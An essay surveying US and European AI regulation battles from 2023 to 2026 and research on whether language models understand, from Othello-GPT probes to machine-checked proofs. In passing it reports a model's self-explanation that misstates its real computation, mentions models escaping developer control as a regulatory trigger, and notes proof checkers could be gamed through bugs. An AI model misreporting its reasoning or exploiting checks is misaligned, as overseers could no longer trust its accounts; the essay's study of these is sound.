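Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, published on the legal website Lawfare, argued that the quarrel between the two camps, which they called "doomers" and "ethicists", was stopping governments from acting. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Toner had been on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. They argued that both camps and the public wanted regulation, but that the camps were "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists" by attacking each other.

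The lobbyists did not need to side with either AI ethics or AI safety. Arnold and Toner quote a technology executive who wanted no regulation until there was "meaningful harm that is actually happening, not imaginary scenarios". They also cite a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both existential risk and tech ethics under the heading "The Enemy". Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, and most had stalled.

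Arnold and Toner proposed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons, without first deciding whether language models understand anything. Governments could hire people who know about AI and fund better ways to measure what systems do. Independent auditors could check companies' products under a public board, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. A public body with investigative powers could keep a record of AI incidents, and the law could clarify when developers are liable for the damage they cause.

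Arnold and Toner do not name a bill that failed because of the feud. Industry would have opposed binding rules anyway, and bills stall for many reasons. Good evidence for their charge would be a bill that lost votes, witnesses or endorsements because one camp objected to the other's agenda, and that might have passed with that support. Such evidence is hard to find even if the charge is true, because people who stay out of a campaign rarely publish their reasons.

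### A presidential order and a British summit

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave each community much of what it had asked for. Developers had to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order also directed federal agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms in housing and public benefits. MeriTalk lists safety and security among the order's headings, along with privacy, civil rights and support for workers.

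Groups that worked on present harms praised both the testing requirements and the discrimination provisions in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. EPIC (2023), a privacy organisation, welcomed both in one press release, as did the campaign group Accountable Tech in its *Statement on President Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2023). Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, said that nobody could deal with AI's future risks "without adequately dealing with the present" (AI Now Institute, *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*). So the government had already combined the safety and ethics agendas in the year when the public quarrels were at their worst. But this was much easier than passing a law, because an executive order needs no majority in Congress.

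President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Republicans had promised this in their platform, complaining that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The civil rights provisions may have helped make the safety provisions a target, but Republicans also objected to the reporting rule because Biden had based it on a law meant for defence production. The order ended because Trump won the election, and better relations between the two communities would have done little to change that.

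The British government's AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed his order, and it got a very different reception. More than 100 organisations signed a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The AFL-CIO, the TUC's American counterpart, was among the signatories. The letter, as quoted by UNI Global Union, calls the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by companies that were trying to shape the rules.

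The disagreement clearly lost the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park some endorsements. Its effect on policy is harder to see, since the summit could not pass laws and Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. The open letter criticising the summit also complained that the organisers had left out workers and the communities most affected by AI. In the same week, groups with similar concerns welcomed President Biden's executive order, which included both safety tests for advanced models and protections for workers. This suggests that being excluded bothered these groups more than the discussion of extinction did.

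### California's vetoed bill

The day after Arnold and Toner's article appeared, the California Assembly passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

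The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored the bill with Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which works mainly on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

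People's views on whether language models understand did not predict which side they took on the bill. Hinton thought that the models did and Marcus thought that they did not, but both supported it. Ng and LeCun also disagreed about whether the models understand, and both opposed it. The bill defined the models it covered by how much money and computing power went into them.

AI Now and DAIR did not sponsor the bill. The bill did not address discrimination or the treatment of data workers, so the ethics community had little reason to spend time on it. The closest thing to a test of Arnold and Toner's charge in these years is whether their help would have made a difference.

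Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law for only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. These objections to the AI safety community's bill were close to an argument typical of AI ethics. Scholars at the FAccT conference had said in 2023 that systems at every level of capability can do harm.

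There are two reasons not to read too much into Newsom's criticism of SB 1047. Companies that had lobbied against the bill for months also criticised its focus on large models, so Newsom need not have taken the point from the ethics community. And a month earlier, the same legislature had let AB 2930 die without a final vote. That bill addressed the high-stakes decisions Newsom said SB 1047 neglected, by requiring companies to check whether automated decisions discriminated against people. If lawmakers had been waiting for such a bill, AB 2930 should have done better.

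Both houses of the California legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but the governor vetoed it, and legislators had not overridden a veto in over forty years. An endorsement from well-known critics of AI companies might have made the veto more embarrassing, but endorsements from unions and a national women's organisation had not prevented it.

### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have blocked laws that mattered to both communities, including rules on automated hiring and safety requirements for the largest models. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

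The ban drew large and varied opposition from civil rights groups, unions, AI safety organisations, child-safety campaigners, Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the final revolt with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, wanted to protect a Tennessee law against imitating musicians' voices. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote a newspaper article against the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill in the House, said she had not known the ban was in it.

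The vote margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove it once he saw that it would lose. Still, the campaign shows that the two communities could oppose the same measure without settling their disagreements. Each had its own state laws to defend, and they didn't have to write a joint text or decide which harms came first. Such a coalition is much easier to build than one that has to agree on a new law.

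The ban's supporters tried again in November 2025, when Republicans sought to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). When that failed too, the White House ordered the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI laws, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), an essay by Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts.

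### Two state laws and a statement

Newsom signed Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Encode and Economic Security Project Action were again sponsors, and this time Anthropic endorsed the bill. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after securing amendments that brought it closer to California's.

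The main change since 2024 was that the bills required less of companies. SB 53 dropped the requirement that companies be able to shut a model down and the broad threat of lawsuits over catastrophes. Wiener also drew on a report by a group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto. Both laws passed, although the ethics community's research institutes did not lead the campaign for either. A bill on advanced AI could evidently pass without the camps reconciling if it required less of companies.

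The Future of Life Institute took a broader approach in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The institute cited the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity as concerns, along with human extinction. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden.

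Bender, who regards superintelligence as a fantasy, did not sign. Doubts about understanding had a more direct effect here than in the legislative fights, because people who think nobody can build superintelligence have little reason to support prohibiting it. Even some people who think it could be built might believe that signing would help the companies advertise. But the institute found many allies elsewhere, and no vote depended on the missing signatures.

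### The federal fights of 2026

In June 2026 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a draft federal bill that would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, meaning states could not have enforced them. One safety group thought the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

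Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO and a safety organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, all opposed the pre-emption. The AFL-CIO had signed the letter against the Bletchley summit less than three years earlier. If the feud were still determining people's choices, the union federation might have defended only state laws about work and not those on advanced models. House Democrats' commission on AI also rejected the draft, saying that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment".

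Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July ("frontier" models are the most advanced ones). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national rules on transparency, outside audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk that vary with the developer's size. The FRONTIER Act became the main AI safety bill in Congress, although many Democrats still refused to support it.

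In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophe. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The expected damage would have to exceed $1 billion, or more than 50 people would have to face death or serious injury. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had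 escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators could take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The draft infuriated safety advocates, including Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets requirements for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

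Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but finds it unsatisfactory. Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on pre-emption. The fiercest argument over a safety bill that autumn was between a company founded by safety researchers and other members of the safety community.

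Democrats were producing rival plans at the same time, because they expected to win the midterm elections. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes several, including one from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and another from Cantwell. Pre-emption was one of the main differences between these plans and the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal in 2026 | Power over a dangerous model | State laws on frontier AI |
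|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | The government could block its release, and the company could challenge this in court. | Would override them |
| Beyer and Jacobs's planned bill | The government would have an "emergency switch". | Both sponsors dislike overriding them |
| Cantwell's framework | Officials and independent experts would watch it constantly. | Does not discuss them |
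| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it. | Would override them, and would stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, with Trahan's planned changes | The government could order corrections or pause it. | The July version would override them |

The FRONTIER Act thus comes close to meeting the first half of the test for Arnold and Toner's charge, since it lost support among people who wanted regulation. But it lost that support for different reasons, as many Democrats objected to pre-emption and their leaders were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them. Hashim and Irwin do not describe any of them as objecting that the bill dealt with catastrophe instead of bias.

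The two camps' political associations were also changing. In 2024 Arnold and Toner placed the ethicists close to the left, and many of the doomers close to technology libertarians or national security hawks. By October 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, were sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that progressive groups had warned candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) counted both men among the "strange bedfellows" of a growing backlash to AI.

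The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 1 December Trahan wrote that she was revising the FRONTIER Act to put independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories and make developers report near misses. She also wanted answers about who is liable when an AI agent hurts someone and whether people will still have jobs. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported three days later that the party saw the speed of AI development as a reason to act. The new majority would still need some Republican votes, and Trump could veto whatever it passed.

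### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that the division weakened coalitions is separate from the distraction argument but related to it. If warnings about extinction reduced concern about bias, the ethics community would have good reason to avoid joint campaigns. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this effect in about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

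In three online experiments, some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, while others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Everyone then said how much various risks worried them. If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who had read about catastrophe should have been less worried about present harms than people who had not.

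Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, so they had evidently taken the headlines in, but their concern about present harms stayed as high as before. Throughout, they were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich reports that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi both concluded that public debate need not choose between the two.

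A finding of no effect is convincing only if the study was large enough to detect one. With 10,800 people across three experiments, and three or four groups of similar size in each, each group would have roughly 1,000 people. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, about an eighth of a standard deviation. The researchers also don't seem to have wanted to defend the safety community. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes calls the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom", and argues that any bias would have been against that community.

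The experiments can't show what happens when people have to choose between concerns, because participants could say that both bias and extinction were very worrying. Participants also read a few headlines and answered straight away, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists and constituents for years. The study therefore doesn't settle the stronger version of the distraction argument, which concerns the limited time and money of officials and funders. It does undermine the simpler claim that talk of doom makes the public stop caring about present harms.

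Testing the stronger version would require different records, such as the hours that congressional committees spent on each kind of harm before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. If time spent on discrimination fell as time spent on catastrophe rose, that would support the argument. If both rose, new interest in AI was probably giving each side more attention.

### Other reasons why rules failed

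Industry lobbying explains the fate of these bills better than the division does, partly because companies also fought bills that addressed only one community's concerns. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by automated systems. The law didn't address loss of control of AI, so arguments about extinction could not have split its supporters. Companies campaigned against it anyway, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025. That month, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who opposed strict rules.

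Competition with China gave opponents of regulation an argument they could use against any kind of rule. Trahan writes that the Trump administration used it even against the most basic transparency rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a similar complaint from the ethics side, describing a "total reversal" in the federal position and a chill on regulation in Europe. Party control mattered at least as much, because it determined what happened to Biden's order and, after the 2026 midterms, changed which bills had a chance of passing.

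Europe is a useful comparison because researchers there had the same quarrel. The European Union still adopted its AI Act in 2024, with rules for systems that make decisions about jobs or credit and separate rules for the most powerful general models. Legislators could put both agendas into one law without the two camps reconciling. But they had started drafting it before ChatGPT was released, and European companies had much less to lose from the rules for the largest models.

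This makes it unlikely that the division was the main reason for any particular defeat between 2023 and 2026. It may have done more damage earlier in the process, when bills might have gone unwritten because their likely supporters weren't speaking to each other, though nobody can say how many. In 2023 and early 2024, when Congress was newly interested and industry had not yet organised, a joint campaign for audits and liability might have got further than two separate ones. Arnold and Toner had watched that period most closely.

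### The case for staying separate

Some disagreement between allies may be useful, because separate campaigns could reach more people in total than a merged one, which might keep only the demands that nobody objected to. The vote on the state-law ban brought in senators who cared about musicians or children and might have refused to join a campaign about racial bias or extinction. Bannon could sign a statement against superintelligence that did not mention discrimination. A union can persuade its members to care about surveillance at work without convincing them that a machine may one day take over.

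There is some evidence that different messages work on different people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the warnings to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so their work is practical advice as well as research. It supports using more than one message, although a single coalition could do that too.

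Merging could also weaken laws. A bill that covers both hiring software and superhuman AI will have more opponents than a bill on either one, and its sponsors may scale back both parts to get it passed. The ethics community could fear that its part would be cut first, as happened when the British government renamed its safety institute. Safety advocates could worry that arguments about race and gender would lose them the Republican votes they need.

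Separation also makes it easier for opponents to strike a deal with one side. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy writer Anton Leicht urged safety advocates to bargain over pre-emption with the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop quickly. Leicht thought both groups were about to lose influence within their own coalitions as AI became a mass political issue. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht adds that safety advocates had little reason to settle because they believed their position would improve with time. Such a deal would have excluded the ethics community.

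Anthropic's draft shows how a deal could work in the other direction. It would override state laws on catastrophic risk but leave civil rights and child-safety laws alone, so groups that care only about civil rights and child safety would lose nothing by accepting it. In June the ACLU and the AFL-CIO opposed pre-emption anyway. They may find it harder to oppose in 2027 if a Democratic Congress offers them job protections in exchange.

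## What experiments and results showed about understanding, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who argued about whether language models understand needed to know what goes on inside them, and from 2022 some began to study this. Bender and colleagues had written in *Stochastic Parrots* that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". The first well-known experiment to test that claim used a board game.

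### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them, so one move can change the colour of several discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict a legal next move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square, such as A4.

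After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. Memorisation can't explain this, because Othello has far too many possible games. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, and it still made almost no illegal moves in those games. Othello-GPT was therefore competent in the behavioural sense, but it could have reached its answers in many ways.

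To find out how, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate program that uses numbers from partway through the network's computation to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. Similarly, the heat of a laptop's case shows how hard the processor is working, but cooling the case won't change the result of the calculation. In *They Infer What You Meant*, three of the language models represented the sender's intent but didn't act on it.

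Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, left the list of moves alone and let the network finish computing. If the network worked out its moves from an internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, its predictions differed from those moves on an average of 0.12 squares, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. It did equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which rules out that it was recalling similar games.

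The Othello-GPT result is good evidence that a network can build a world model from form alone. It isn't evidence about grounding, because the network has no contact with Othello discs, or about intent, because the network wasn't trying to win or communicate.

The list of moves determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and two colleagues largely answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Li's simplest probes, which only add up the network's internal numbers with different weights, had been wrong on about a fifth of the squares. Nanda and colleagues found that such probes work very well if they label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so it represents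 the board from the point of view of whoever moves next. A weighted sum is too simple to compute the state of an Othello game from the moves, so the network must be computing it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy, and represented it in very similar ways.

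Other researchers found that such representations can be patchy. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong concluded that Othello-GPT tracks the board with many narrow rules, often specific to particular squares, instead of one general rule for flipping discs. The same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan. The network almost always gave a legal next turn, but when they reconstructed the street map its answers implied, the map contained streets that couldn't exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. They also tested two Othello networks and found a coherent model of the game in the one trained on random games but not in the one trained on championship games.

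In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces between bodies, the law of gravity it implied was nonsense. In Mitchell and Krakauer's terms, the network could predict orbits, as Kepler did, but lacked the concept Newton used to explain them.

Both sides can use these results. The Othello intervention refutes the general claim that a system trained only to predict sequences can't contain a model of what the sequences describe. The taxi experiment shows how badly such a system can fail when conditions change slightly, which matters to anyone a company or government uses it on.

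### Tracing a chatbot's steps

Othello-GPT handled only one game, and a chatbot might work differently. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Individual units in such a network tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers replaced dense parts of the network with sparse ones that people can interpret, as Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic explains in TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen*. Each unit of the replacement, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested their findings by changing features in the original model.

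One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's Dallas features activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, two cities that often appear together in text, so the model was using a shortcut as well as two-step reasoning. Hinton had argued from the puzzle about house paint that something inside a language model must combine facts in this way, and the researchers had now observed this for at least one easy question.

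In another example, the model had to rhyme with a first line ending in "grab it". It activated features for "rabbit" before writing any of the second line, then ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it ended the line with "habit" instead. Piantadosi and Hill had conjectured in 2022 that language models do some planning of this kind. The result weakens the view that the model only ever looks one word ahead. It is much weaker evidence of communicative intent, since choosing a rhyme in advance doesn't require wanting a reader to know something.

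The arithmetic example is the hardest to reconcile with trusting a model's account of itself. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, the other determined that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

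The model could add, but its explanation of how it added didn't match its actual method. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, and had learned to add in some other way during training. Similarly, if a bank asks a language model why it turned down a loan application, the model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Safety researchers have the same problem when they read a model's stated reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

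The work has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore cases where it worked, and the computations it could not untangle may be messier. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it later released tools that let outsiders trace openly available models.

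### Towers, ferries and a collapse in accuracy

Three months later, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the failure study that sceptics cited most. The researchers included Samy Bengio, who had left Google after the dismissals there. The study tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. It used puzzles because the researchers could raise the difficulty in small steps and check every move.

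In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *N* discs takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero. As puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that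 takes 11, perhaps because the web contains many more solutions to the tower.

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Lawsen thanked Claude Opus for doing most of the writing and later explained that the piece had started as a joke, but it made two serious points. First, Apple had scored models as failing some river puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat with three seats. Second, a model that has to list thousands of moves may run out of space or stop early even if it has the right method. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves for a 15-disc tower, they did well. The comment concludes that the open question is whether tests "can distinguish reasoning from typing".

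Neither point explains the whole result. The models were already failing river-crossing puzzles that have solutions. They also scored zero on the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, or very roughly 10,000 tokens, even though they had room for about 64,000. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model's ability to write one is weak evidence of reasoning.

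A simpler reason to expect a steep fall in accuracy is that one wrong move spoils the answer, so a model with the same chance of getting each move right would still fail more often on longer solutions.

| Discs | Moves | Perfect answers at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model could therefore go from solving most towers to solving none without any change in how it works. A person with pencil and paper would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, but one who understood the procedure could keep checking for mistakes, which these models did not do reliably. Such mistakes also do not easily explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

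The study showed that the competence of mid-2025 models was narrower than their fluent written reasoning suggested. It did not examine the models' internals, so it can't show whether they represented the puzzle internally. Developers have since replaced every system it tested, so citing the collapse as a fact about "current" models repeats the mistake that Bowman complained of in 2021.

### Proofs that a computer can check

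A little over a year after the Apple study, AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. In August 2026, according to Anthropic, a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but built on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the proportion of cases known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that mathematicians had been sharing rumours about where the proof came from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

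On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by the model. They fall into 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Most results came from one prompt to one agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

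One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns a network of points, each of which needs one of *k* colours. Every link has a rule that pairs the colours off, so the colour at one end leaves exactly one permitted colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour at a single point and following the rules outwards.

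The difficulty arises when a few rules have to be broken. The conjecture says that for any small number *ε*, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network in which some colouring obeys a share 1 − *ε* of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than a share *ε*. This means that a fast, reliable method for telling them apart would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) says more plainly that even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find.

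The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes messages she wrote on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", but that the paper was so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it, and that many of its citations were irrelevant.

The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

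People still have to check that the computer is proving the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

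On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given *n* can differ from a simple estimate. The difference should be no larger than about the square root of *n*, apart from a slowly growing factor. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million and the estimate is about 78,628, a difference of about 130, while the square root of a million is 1,000.

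The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without errors. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had compared the theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and had run the proof through several independent checkers. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

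Claude and Levent Alpöge produced the Riemann proof together. In Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that the collaboration had lasted months. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what an AI system can do by itself than the October results, most of which needed only a prompt. More results followed within days. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recounts that both OpenAI and Anthropic proved an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture, and that OpenAI proved exactly how fast the best methods for multiplying large matrices can be.

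### Copying, luck and the proofs

Aaronson (2026) was joking about the 2021 metaphor in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but it raises a fair question about how sceptics explain a language model's correct answers. They could easily say that the answer might be somewhere in the training text, as with GPT-3's advice about bears, or that the model might have made a lucky guess.

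Copying doesn't explain these results, because nobody had published a proof for the models to copy. An unpublished human proof could conceivably exist in a particular case, as was rumoured for Navier–Stokes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis. But Masullo's approach is different and by his own account far from ready, and nobody has suggested that hidden human proofs existed for hundreds of problems at once. The models did reuse known techniques, as human mathematicians do. But if "stitching together" old material includes combining techniques into a proof that specialists had failed to find for decades, the phrase no longer describes a limitation.

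Luck is an even less plausible explanation. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 choices between two options, and only one option each time can lead to a proof. A program that made a trillion random attempts every second since the Big Bang would have made about 2^98 attempts, enough to get 98 of those choices right. This is a rough estimate because real proofs usually allow more than one route, but 17 million lines contain many places to make a mistake.

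An AI system can improve its odds of proving a theorem by having Lean check each step as it goes. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to the theorem. Almost no valid steps are useful, so some part of the system has to select those that are.

The proofs also avoid a weakness in older tests, because a proof checker offers none of the verbal cues that BERT had relied on. A system could in principle exploit a bug in the checker, and Lean has had bugs, so the volunteers used several checkers written in different programming languages.

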